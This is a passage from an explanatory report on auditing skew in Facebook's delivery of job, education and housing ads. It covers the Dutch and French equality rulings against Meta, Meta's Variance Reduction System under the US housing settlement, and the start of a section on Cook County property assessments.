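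Similar qualifications also don't guarantee similar interest. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart advertisement, and Facebook's system may have predicted this correctly. The experiment can't distinguish an accurate prediction from a stereotype. Either way, the prediction affects who learns about the job.

### Advertisements for colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. Black students made up 25% of enrollment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public universities, choosing institutions that offered online degrees and admitted a large share of applicants. Each target audience contained equal numbers of Black and white voters.

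The first six runs used neutral pictures of campuses or logos. In all six, the for-profit college's advertisement reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's, and the difference was significant in five. The next runs used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, with a Black person for the for-profit college and a white person for the public one. The skew grew, from 7 to 11 percentage points in one pair, and was significant for all three pairs. In a further test, an advertisement for DeVry University, whose marketing or recruitment had previously drawn legal scrutiny, had an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University.

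These pairs are less closely matched than the delivery jobs. At Strayer University, one of the for-profit colleges, 79% of students were Black, so Black users may have been more familiar with its name. The researchers tried to limit such effects by avoiding elite colleges and sampling voters at random, but could not eliminate them.

### What later audits found

The job results are historical, because Meta's correction system now covers job advertisements. Platforms also change in less visible ways. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok's video recommendations and found that their results reproduced poorly and did not stay valid for long. Although that study covered videos rather than advertisements, it is a reason not to assume that Facebook's results from 2019 or LinkedIn's from 2021 describe either platform today.

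More recent evidence suggests that race remained a problem on Meta. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared advertisements with and without the correction. Without it, audiences were more than ten percentage points from the estimated racial baseline in all 18 runs, but within five points of the baseline for sex in 15 of 18. The researchers had chosen several of the advertisements because they expected their audiences to skew.

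Auditors may also have missed some racial skew. Few American states publish voters' race, so auditors elsewhere have to infer it from names and addresses. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) proved that, under their assumptions, errors in this inference make a real skew look smaller but do not create one where none exists. In their North Carolina sample, about 47% of the people whom a common method labelled Black were in fact white, so a large part of the "Black" audience received the treatment meant for white users. In simulations with a target audience of 10,000, an auditor would have missed the skew when a platform showed an advertisement to Black users at roughly 8% to 26% below the neutral rate. The researchers recovered the skew by correcting for the expected errors, but they had not yet tried the correction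 on real advertisements.

Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) measured skew without pairs in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*. They analysed more than 110,000 advertisements from the 2024 European Parliament elections in 25 countries. None of the advertisements in their regression targeted men or women. After adjusting for content, competition, age targeting and country, they found that the gap between men's and women's shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties, or about 3.1 points in men's share alone. The sample is far larger than in any paired experiment and covers real campaigns, but statistical adjustment can't ensure that two parties faced the same rivals for the same users. The result may reflect the delivery algorithm, as the researchers suggest, or differences that their data did not capture.

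### What a paired experiment leaves out

A paired experiment measures the platform's contribution, not the total disparity that people experience. In the invented auction described earlier, a retailer's bids left a careers site with an audience of 800 men and 500 women. If the site had run a second advertisement beside the first and the platform had treated both alike, each audience would have been about 38% women, with no difference between them. An auditor would correctly conclude that the platform's predictions had added no skew between the two advertisements, but women would still have been less likely to see either of them. In their education audit, Imana and colleagues likewise count two advertisements that both reach a 60% Black audience as showing no bias by the platform.

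Comparing paired advertisements can also hide part of the platform's own effect. If its system steers all job advertisements towards men, both advertisements in a pair will have that skew, so the difference between them won't show it.

Results from this method also depend on competing bids. Meta's ranking multiplies the bid by the estimated chance of a response, then adds a quality score. Leaving the quality score aside, suppose two job advertisements each bid 20 cents to reach a woman, but the platform expects her to be a quarter less likely to respond to one of them, so it ranks that one as if it had bid 15 cents. Either advertisement could beat a best rival offer worth 12 cents, but only the one she is more likely to respond to could beat an offer worth 18 cents. The same prediction can therefore cause no skew one week and a large skew the next, so even a carefully controlled result can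 go out of date when rivals change their bids.

Repeating the experiment is expensive. The 2021 audit cost nearly $5,000 and took months to prepare, and Corpus and Koenecke note that such costs discourage advertisers from using these methods on their own campaigns. If the platform's ordinary counts by sex show a gap, an employer may still need a paired test to decide whether to change the advertisement or raise its bid.

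## The Dutch and French rulings on Facebook job advertisements

In 2025 equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex. The evidence came from a simpler test than the paired experiments. Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, had bought job advertisements on Facebook and recorded who saw them. The Dutch body also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its system for stereotyping and to counteract it.

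### Global Witness's test

Global Witness first ran the test in the United Kingdom in 2021, using advertisements for real vacancies. According to the law firm RPC's note on the case, *NGO submits complaints on allegedly discriminatory algorithms for job ads*, Global Witness asked Facebook to generate clicks on the link, so the platform showed each advertisement to the people it predicted were most likely to click.

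In 2023 Global Witness repeated the test in the United Kingdom and extended it to the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa. *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), its report on the Dutch and French results, states that Global Witness required only that viewers be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023) reports that, for the Dutch test, Global Witness posted nine gender-neutral advertisements between 22 March and 23 April, with links to real vacancies on the job site Indeed.

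| Job advertised | Where and when | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | UK, 2021 | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | UK, 2021 | 95% women |
| Pilot | UK, 2021 | 75% men |
| Psychologist | UK, 2021 | 77% women |
| Mechanic | Six countries, 2023 | 90.9% men |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries, 2023 | 78.6% women |
| Mechanic | Netherlands, 2023 | 96% men |
| Receptionist | Netherlands, 2023 | 97% women |
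| Chef | Netherlands, 2023 | 79% men |
| Psychologist | India, 2023 | 39% women |
| Pilot | South Africa, 2023 | 45% women |

The 2021 figures come from Global Witness itself. Ekklesia, a British news site, reported the six-country figures and those for Dutch receptionists and chefs. The figure for Dutch mechanics comes from Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants in the Netherlands. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recorded the figures in the last two rows, which are exceptions to the general pattern. Global Witness also tried the test in Indonesia, but Facebook could not identify the sex of many viewers there.

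### What the test does and does not control for

Global Witness did not choose its viewers by sex, so its own targeting can't explain the skew. Competing bids probably don't explain most of it either. A higher price for reaching women might help to explain why 96% of those who saw the Dutch mechanic advertisement were men, but not why 97% of those who saw the receptionist advertisement were women. Competition might have varied between days within the month, but this could hardly produce a gap of 93 percentage points in the share of men. Chance can't explain the gap either. Even if only 100 people had seen each advertisement, the Z-test used in the paired experiments would give a value of about 13, far above the threshold for significance.

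The test does not control for qualifications or interest. A mechanic and a preschool teacher need different training, whereas the delivery drivers in Imana and colleagues' experiments did not. Facebook might have predicted correctly that more men would click on the mechanic vacancy. Global Witness had also asked Facebook to optimise for clicks rather than viewers, which may have widened the skew.

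The results also lack a baseline, the share of women among the people each advertisement could have reached. This matters little for the Dutch mechanic advertisement, because 4% is far below women's share of users whether that share is 40% or 60%. It matters more for the Indian psychologist advertisement, because if women were only a third of Facebook's users in India, an audience that was 39% women would be more female than expected, and the apparent exception would fit the pattern.

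The test is strong evidence that Facebook delivered different job advertisements to very different audiences, but weaker evidence about why. Evidence that the audiences differed can be enough for a discrimination complaint, even if the cause is uncertain.

### The Dutch opinion

*Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages people of a particular sex, ethnicity or other protected group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that the legal test is the practice's effect, not anyone's intention, and suggests that AI systems probably cause accidental indirect discrimination more often than intentional discrimination.

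The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under Dutch equal-treatment law, had dealt with an algorithm before the Meta case, when the dating app Breeze asked it about the app's own matching system. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) describes how the Institute first checked that the law applied, then ruled out direct discrimination, and then found indirect discrimination. The Meta case instead began with a complaint in June 2023 from Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation.

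The Institute issued Opinion 2025-17 on 18 February 2025. According to the account that Prakken d'Oliveira published for the complainants, the Institute reasoned in four steps.

1. **The law applies to Meta.** Offering job advertisements on Facebook is a service under equal-treatment law. Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, therefore may not discriminate by sex when it provides that service, even though it isn't the employer.
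2. **The evidence creates a presumption.** Global Witness's research was enough for the Institute to presume prohibited indirect discrimination. The complainants did not have to explain how the algorithm produced the skew.
3. **Meta has to rebut the presumption.** The Institute decided that it had failed to do so.
4. **Meta has a duty of care.** It must monitor and investigate how far its advertising algorithm stereotypes people, and take measures to neutralise the effect. The Institute derived this duty from the general interest that equal-treatment law serves, and found that Meta had not shown that it had met it.

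MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds detail on the third step. Meta acknowledged that data about a user's gender could be part of the algorithm, and did not refute the argument that using this data could promote stereotyping. The Institute was concerned that the algorithm learns from clicks. If men click on mechanic vacancies more often, the system shows more of these vacancies to men, and women have fewer chances to click and change the pattern. Global Witness's test could not show this feedback loop because it measured audiences over a few weeks without tracking how they changed.

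Not every difference in who saw the ads led to a finding against Meta. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the research also found differences by age but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

### The French decision

On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights watchdog, ruled that Facebook's system for distributing job offers indirectly discriminated by gender. Two women's rights organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had brought the complaint with Global Witness, relying on the 2023 research. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the central finding, that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender".

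That wording comes close to describing direct discrimination, in which someone is treated worse because of their sex. Direct and indirect discrimination are hard to tell apart when gender is one of many inputs to a prediction about clicks. The distinction can affect the outcome of a case, because a company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, while the exceptions for direct discrimination are much narrower.

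The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make the display of job advertisements non-discriminatory, as NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports, and gave them three months. The published accounts of the decision describe this required result but no separate duty to monitor. Still, Meta could hardly show that it had achieved the result without counting who sees the advertisements.

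### Meta's defence

Meta's main public defence is that it does not let advertisers target employment, housing or credit advertisements by gender. It said this in a 2023 statement, which Dotto (2025) quotes in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. According to Meta, the restrictions apply in the United States, Canada and more than 40 places in Europe, including France and the Netherlands. It added that it was working with academics and human rights groups on algorithmic fairness.

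The restrictions address a real problem. In Global Witness's 2021 investigation, Facebook approved job advertisements that deliberately excluded women or people over 55, though Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. But a ban on targeting by advertisers does not control who within the target audience the platform shows an advertisement to. Global Witness's other advertisements targeted both men and women, so the ban would not have affected them. Such a ban can also stop an advertiser from correcting a skew in who sees its advertisement, as the STEM campaign showed.

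Facebook gave a more relevant answer in 2021, when it told Global Witness that it tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. This explains why the platform might use gender, but even if it predicts average interest accurately, a woman who wants to be a mechanic is less likely to hear about the job. To defend itself on these grounds, Facebook would have to show why the benefit to users and advertisers justified that disadvantage, and address whether it could have achieved the same benefit with less skew.

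According to Anadolu Ajansı, Meta also argued in the Dutch proceedings that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The Institute ruled on the complaint anyway. Meta declined to comment on the Dutch opinion, but it publicly rejected the French decision and told reporters it was assessing its options.

### Legal force and what happened next

Neither decision forces Meta to change its system. The Dutch Institute's opinions are not legally binding, although HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* calls this one an order. A complainant who wants an enforceable judgment has to go to court, where the opinion can serve as evidence. The Défenseur des droits can investigate and make recommendations, but Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz (2026) note in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés* that it cannot impose sanctions.

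The French deadline passed in January 2026, if counted from the date of the decision. Anadolu Ajansı's article of 16 October 2026 recounts both rulings and the deadline, but mentions no resulting change to the algorithm and no penalty. Bannor nevertheless called the Dutch opinion a precedent, because it was the first time a European equality body had confirmed that a large technology company had such a duty of care. This is the view of someone whose organisation brought the case, and later courts are free to disagree.

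Meta had already changed its delivery of such advertisements in the United States, where a legal settlement required it to correct skew in housing advertisements. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told CNN (2025) that it was "outrageous" that the company had not made the same changes worldwide. The American system makes it harder to argue that measuring and reducing skew is technically impossible, although it doesn't prove that Meta could remove every skew in Europe.

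### Why not measuring is no defence

Under the Dutch reasoning, a company cannot excuse a disparity by saying that it never measured it and so did not know about it. Once outside evidence has created a presumption of discrimination, the company needs evidence to rebut it. The best evidence would normally be its own record of who saw which advertisements, and without that record it has little to offer. The duty of care also makes the lack of monitoring a failing in itself, whether or not the company intended or knew about the effect.

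This shifts some of the work away from the people affected, who are badly placed to do it. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that indirect discrimination can stay hidden from both the organisation and the victim. A woman who never sees a mechanic vacancy has no reason to suspect that Facebook showed it to men. Global Witness could discover the skew because it had placed the advertisements and Facebook gave it figures by sex. An advertiser would have no such figures for race or religion.

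As the complainants' lawyers describe it, the duty does not specify which audience a company should use as a baseline, how large a skew requires action or how often to check. Suppose women are half of Facebook's users in a country but 10% of the country's trained mechanics, and an advertisement for mechanics reaches an audience that is 20% women. Women are heavily under-represented in that audience compared with all users, but over-represented compared with trained mechanics. Both 2025 papers on discrimination law criticise the ban on indirect discrimination for not providing a clear rule, and a monitoring team would face that uncertainty whenever it set a threshold.

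Complaints are also a slow substitute for monitoring. The Dutch opinion came 20 months after the complaint and the French decision 28 months after it, and both relied on advertisements from 2023. Meta could have checked who was seeing job advertisements while they were running, when a correction could have helped the people who were not being shown them.

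## Meta's system for measuring and correcting skew during delivery

A legal settlement in June 2022 required Meta to correct skew in its American housing advertisements. Meta promised to build a system that measures who is seeing each advertisement and adjusts delivery while the advertisement runs, and it introduced this Variance Reduction System in January 2023. In an external evaluation published in 2025, Imana and colleagues found that the system reduced skew but raised the cost of reaching each person.

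The case began in 2018 with a complaint by the US housing department. The Justice Department later alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as sex and race to decide who saw housing advertisements, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and accepted court supervision. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily applied the system to job and credit advertisements too.

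### The measurement and the correction

The system is a control loop, like a thermostat. It measures a result, compares it with a target, makes an adjustment and measures again. For each advertisement, it takes these steps:

1. It identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days.
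2. It calculates each group's *eligible ratio*, the group's share of all the advertising impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
3. Once the advertisement is running, it calculates each group's *delivery ratio*, the group's share of this advertisement's impressions so far.
4. It combines the differences between the two ratios into one number, which Meta calls the variance.
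5. It raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the ratios closer together, then returns to step 3.

The formula for the variance, which is not the quantity that statisticians call by that name, is:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum covers either men and women or four racial groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other). Suppose men received 0.4 of an advertisement's impressions and women 0.6, while the eligible ratio is 0.5 for each. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible ratio, one impression in ten would have to go to a man instead of a woman. The formula halves the sum because it counts each of these impressions twice, as an excess for women and a shortfall for men.

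The system makes its adjustment inside the ad auction, where Meta ranks advertisements by their total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

The system multiplies the bid by an extra factor called the multiplier. A multiplier above 1 makes the advertisement more likely to win the auction for that user, and one below 1 makes it less likely.

A machine-learning module chooses the direction of each adjustment. It receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. The summary must still contain information that correlates with sex and race, or the module could not select the users for whom to raise the bid. Advertisers see neither the multiplier nor its effect on what they pay.

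### Correcting a skew without knowing its cause

In the invented auction from the STEM case, the careers site's 20-cent bid won 800 of 1,000 men but 500 of 1,000 women, because rivals bid 25 cents for the other women. If the eligible ratio is 0.5 for each sex, the men's delivery ratio is 800/1,300, or 0.615, and the variance is 11.5%.

Now another 1,000 men and 1,000 women open a page, and the system applies a multiplier of 1.3 to the site's bids for women. Each 20-cent bid counts as 26 cents, so the site's ad reaches all 1,000 women and again reaches 800 men. Over both rounds it has reached 1,600 men and 1,500 women, and the variance has fallen to 1.6%. The system can then lower the multiplier before women become over-represented.

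The system didn't need information about the rivals. If the skew had come from Meta's prediction that women were a quarter less likely to click, the site's bid for a woman would have counted as 15 cents, and a multiplier of 1.33 would have brought it back to 20. Paired experiments are designed to separate these two causes, but a system that acts on the measured result can correct either. It can also respond to a retailer that starts bidding a month after launch, which no earlier test could have included.

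However, the correction raises the site's average price per click from 12 to 15.6 cents unless the platform absorbs the difference, because clicks from the 500 additional women in the second round cost 25 cents each. With a fixed budget, the site would reach fewer people.

The system could also reduce the variance by showing the advertisement to fewer men. If it lowered the site's bid below 12 cents in three of every eight auctions that the site would have won for men, the site would reach 500 men and 500 women. The variance would be zero, but no more women would see the advertisement than before.

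Small or short campaigns may end before the system corrects much of the skew. The settlement's targets apply only to advertisements with at least 300 impressions, and Imana and colleagues saw the system take effect after a few hours.

### What the baseline leaves uncorrected

The system corrects only the difference between the people who could have seen an advertisement and those who did. If 80% of an advertiser's target audience is white, an advertisement can have a variance of zero when 80% of its impressions go to white users.

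In Imana and colleagues' experiments, the system similarly preserved an imbalance that audience matching had introduced. The researchers uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters and of men and women, but Meta matched some groups to accounts more often than others, so the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 45% male. With the system on, an average of 42% of impressions went to Black users and 45% to men.

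Weighting people by impressions also changes the baseline. Suppose an eligible audience contains 1,000 men who each saw 200 advertisements in the past month and 1,000 women who each saw 300. The eligible ratio is 40% men and 60% women, although the audience has equal numbers of each. Because the calculation covers only the last 30 days, the target also changes as the platform's users change. If many women leave the platform, the target share of women falls and the system does not flag a problem.

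An advertiser may want a different baseline. Corpus and Koenecke point out that a public agency might want its audience to resemble the local population or need to reach Spanish speakers, and the system supports neither goal. It measures only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, although the Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination on grounds such as religion, disability and family status.

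### Targets and results

The settlement left the size of the required reduction to later negotiation. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out targets for *coverage*, the share of housing advertisements whose variance is no higher than 10% or 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. This table gives the first and last stages, with the results for two later four-month periods:

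| Impressions | Group measured | Variance no higher than | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
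| At least 300 | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods. The margins for race were narrow in late 2023, at 1.2 points in the closest case, and wider by mid-2024. The targets for race were also looser, and even at the final stage they allowed almost a fifth of the larger advertisements to have a racial variance above 10%.

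These results come from Guidehouse, a consulting firm that served as the independent reviewer. They cover housing advertisements only while the system was running, so they can't show how much of the result the system caused.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta had to report its results every four months. It proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and the settlement barred anyone who had already worked for either side on the case. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and take remedial steps. The settlement provided for formal dispute resolution only after two consecutive misses, and this included at least 60 days of talks before the department could go to court.

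For each advertisement, Guidehouse received the total impressions that each group in the eligible audience had received from all advertisers and the total that each group had received from that advertisement. It put these totals into the variance formula and compared the result with Meta's. The difference was zero for every target in both Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) and its October 2024 report. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves, because any error in them would affect both calculations equally.

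Guidehouse had no records of individual users from the reporting period, so it checked the earlier stages of the calculation with artificial data representing ten days of advertising. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse also ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs. It therefore could do little to verify the impression counts independently, and could not see whether advertisers were paying for the correction. The settlement did allow Guidehouse to ask for more information, and gave the court the final decision if Meta refused.

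The review still found a fault in Meta's sampling. Meta estimates the eligible ratio from a sample of users, normally 6,000, and expects at least 99.9% of its samples to contain at least three quarters of the number requested. In data from late November and December 2023, only 89.8% did. Guidehouse concluded that this could not have changed the outcome, partly because more than 99.7% of samples had at least 385 users, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points. That standard is lenient when one of the targets is a variance of 5%, because the sampling error could be as large as the skew the system is supposed to detect. Most samples were much larger, however, and a full sample of 6,000 has a margin of only about 1.3 points.

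The calculation left out some impressions, for example because Meta did not know a user's sex or could not estimate their postcode area. In another report, Guidehouse noted that its figures also omitted some housing advertisements that advertisers had placed in more than one special category. For both periods in the table, Guidehouse judged that the omitted impressions were too few to affect whether Meta had met its targets.

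### The end of court oversight

The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta had to run the system, meet the targets and submit reports only during that term. No extension appears to be on the public record, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system continued afterwards.

ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's page of special rules for housing, employment and financial advertisements was still online in early September. Those rules govern what advertisers may do, so the page is not evidence that Meta still corrects skew in delivery.

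The Justice Department had permanently given up the claims it held in 2022, but its promise not to start new proceedings over the same allegations lasted only for the term. It could therefore sue over later discrimination, but its Civil Rights Division lost about 75% of its attorneys between January 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026). The housing department's fair housing office, which had investigated the original complaint, also shrank sharply.

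Outsiders can check whether the system still works without relying on either side. Imana and colleagues measured its effect with only the access an ordinary advertiser has, and someone could repeat their experiment.

### The same advertisement with the system on and off

The system switches on when an advertiser declares that an advertisement is about housing. Imana and colleagues therefore ran each of their advertisements twice, once with the housing label and once without. They chose advertisements that were not about housing, because Meta's rules require the label on real housing advertisements. One was for a hair product and another was for golf, and they expected these two to skew strongly by race and sex. The other four were for two universities, an insurance product and a financial product.

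Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. The researchers repeated each comparison on three audiences, once to measure race and once to measure sex, which gave 36 pairs. They showed the two copies to separate random audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other. The copies may therefore have faced different rival advertisers, which earlier paired experiments had avoided.

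The system reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed little correction.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the advertisements run with the system on. This biases the comparison in the system's favour, since those advertisements tend to be close to their own average. However, a separate estimate based on the sizes of the matched audiences differed by only about one percentage point, so the reduction in racial variance is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

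Correcting the skew made advertising less efficient. On average, the copies with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Meta evidently passed at least part of the cost of the correction on to advertisers, as in the second round of the invented auction.

The voluntary extension to jobs and credit appeared to be much weaker. The researchers ran the hair product advertisement under each label and measured the share of impressions that went to Black users:

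| Label | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance under the employment and credit labels stayed above 10%. This result comes from a single advertisement, so it does not show how the system treats job advertisements in general. But Meta had no legal obligation to meet the housing targets for employment or credit advertisements, and it had not published any targets for either category. When Global Witness and others cite the American system as a model for European job advertisements, the relevant comparison is with the weaker version used for employment.

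### How an unfair result could meet the targets

Imana and colleagues also criticised the terms of the settlement, first because the targets count impressions instead of people. Suppose a platform shows a housing advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex receives 100 impressions, so the variance from an equal baseline is zero, even though the advertisement reached 100 men and only one woman. The researchers recommend counting the people reached in each group.

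They also object that an advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. A platform could therefore meet the targets by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest alone. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for racial variance allows 19% of advertisements to miss the threshold. If those were chosen at random, they would account for about 19% of impressions, but the largest 19% accounted for 78.9%. Housing campaigns may vary less in size than political ones, and the researchers do not claim that Meta used this loophole. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would narrow it, and a reviewer could check for its use by comparing the sizes of advertisements that met and missed the threshold.

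The remaining objection is *levelling down*, which means making groups more equal by giving the better-off group less without giving the other group more. The targets don't prevent this, and in the experiments the system reached fewer people in both groups in four of the six pairs for the hair product. Requiring that the correction not reduce total impressions would help, though somebody would have to pay for the more expensive ones. Meta could bear some of that cost, for instance by changing how it prices these advertisements.

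### Splitting the budget instead

To test whether the higher cost was avoidable, Imana and colleagues compared the system with a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the results with those of a single $20 campaign with the system on. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group for the same money.

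The researchers present this as evidence that a better correction is possible. They do not offer it as a finished alternative, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. Meta's ban on targeting by gender stops housing and job advertisers from splitting their own budgets by sex, but Meta could split the budgets for them, as it already does for other purposes.

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in a real campaign, the state agency's Google advertisements for small-business resources. Google labels each user male, female or unknown and does not let advertisers target the unknown group separately, so a simple split between men and women would exclude everyone in that group. Earlier research suggests these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason to include them.

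Their solution was to alternate between two arrangements. In one, the first campaign targeted women and the second targeted men together with unknown users. In the other, the first targeted men and the second targeted women together with unknown users. The arrangements took turns at different times of day and on different days of the week for six weeks in early 2025. The table shows men's share among users with a known gender:

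| | Original campaign | Split, including unknown users | Split, men and women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for clicks: spending | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Optimised for clicks: impressions | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Optimised for website activity: impressions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that the split with unknown users reduced the skew. Their evidence is reasonable for spending but weak for impressions. In the campaign optimised for clicks, men's share of impressions fell by only 0.3 points, and the 99% confidence interval for the new figure (53.3% to 56.1%) contains the entire interval for the old one. The original campaign also ran in a different season, from April to November 2024, so competition may have changed since then.

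The method has a clearer advantage in cost. Impressions were cheaper when the split included unknown users than when it covered only men and women, though still more expensive than in the original campaign. This is consistent with Imana and colleagues' finding that splitting was cheaper than Meta's correction system, since they did not compare splitting with an uncorrected campaign.

The agency's biggest obstacle to monitoring was that its marketing contractor held the data and kept no documentation, so getting figures was slow and depended on individual requests. The agency has since listed the data it will require from future contractors.

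### Users whose group is unknown or estimated

Leaving users of unknown gender out of a calculation can change its result. Suppose a campaign has 440 impressions for men, 360 for women and 200 for users of unknown gender. Men's share of the impressions with known gender is 55%, but their true share could be anywhere from 44%, if all the unknown users were women, to 64%, if all were men. The skew towards men would disappear if 30% of the unknown impressions went to men.

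Corpus and Koenecke tested how much this mattered by simulating the gender of the unknown users. Their estimates hardly changed when they assumed these users were half men and half women or resembled the known users, but the skew towards men grew when they assumed 58% were men. Such a range of estimates is more informative than a single percentage, especially when the unknown group is large.

Race is harder to monitor because platforms usually don't ask for it. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but estimates race with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, which combines a person's surname with their postcode. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people are twice as likely as white people to live in a certain postcode. The odds that someone with that surname and postcode is Black are then (40 × 2) to 60, or a probability of 57%. Meta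 assigns people to a group when the probability passes 50%, so it would count everyone with that surname and postcode as Black and be wrong about 43% of them. Guidehouse found that the measured variance was sensitive to this threshold, but accepted 50% as standard practice.

In outside audits, such errors hide part of a skew. In a control loop, they can also end the correction too early. In another invented example with only Black and white users, the method correctly labels 70% of Black users as Black and wrongly labels 10% of white users as Black. If these rates are the same for people who saw the advertisement and people who could have seen it, then:

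measured variance = true variance × (0.70 − 0.10)

A true variance of 8% would appear as 4.8%, so the advertisement would pass the 5% threshold. A platform could therefore meet its coverage targets even if more advertisements had a substantial racial skew than reported.

Meta also adds random noise to its counts by race so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. Guidehouse expected the noise to increase the measured variance in most cases, which makes the targets harder to meet, though it could reduce the variance for advertisements with few impressions. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta does not disclose in its documentation how much noise it adds. If an outside test disagreed with Meta's figures, the company could attribute the difference to the noise.

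Meta could correct for labelling errors if it knew how often they occurred, but it keeps no record of its users' reported or estimated race. To measure the error rates, it would need to compare its estimates with an outside source, such as the North Carolina voter records that researchers have used.

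## Property valuations in Cook County while house prices moved

The assessor of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, values each home once every three years and normally leaves the figure alone in between. House prices keep moving, so the assessments can become fairer or less fair even though nobody changes them. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) followed the county as it introduced one machine-learning system in three areas over three years. The system removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheap homes in Chicago but made no detectable difference in the suburbs. Liu attributes much of this contrast to house prices.

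### How assessments divide the tax

Local governments decide how much property tax to collect, and each owner's bill is proportional to the assessed value of the home. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, note that a valuation model therefore determines how homeowners share the tax. If the assessor values every home 10% too high, nobody's share changes. But if the assessor overvalues only the cheap homes, their owners pay a larger percentage of what their homes are worth, and everyone else pays less. Economists call this *regressivity*.

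The *assessment ratio* is a home's assessed value divided by its sale price, so it exists only for homes that sell. To see how the ratio varies with price, Liu fitted a line:

ln(assessment ratio) = constant + slope × ln(sale price)

A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio on average. With a slope of −0.43, roughly Chicago's in 2020, a home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio about 26% lower.

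### Two invented homes

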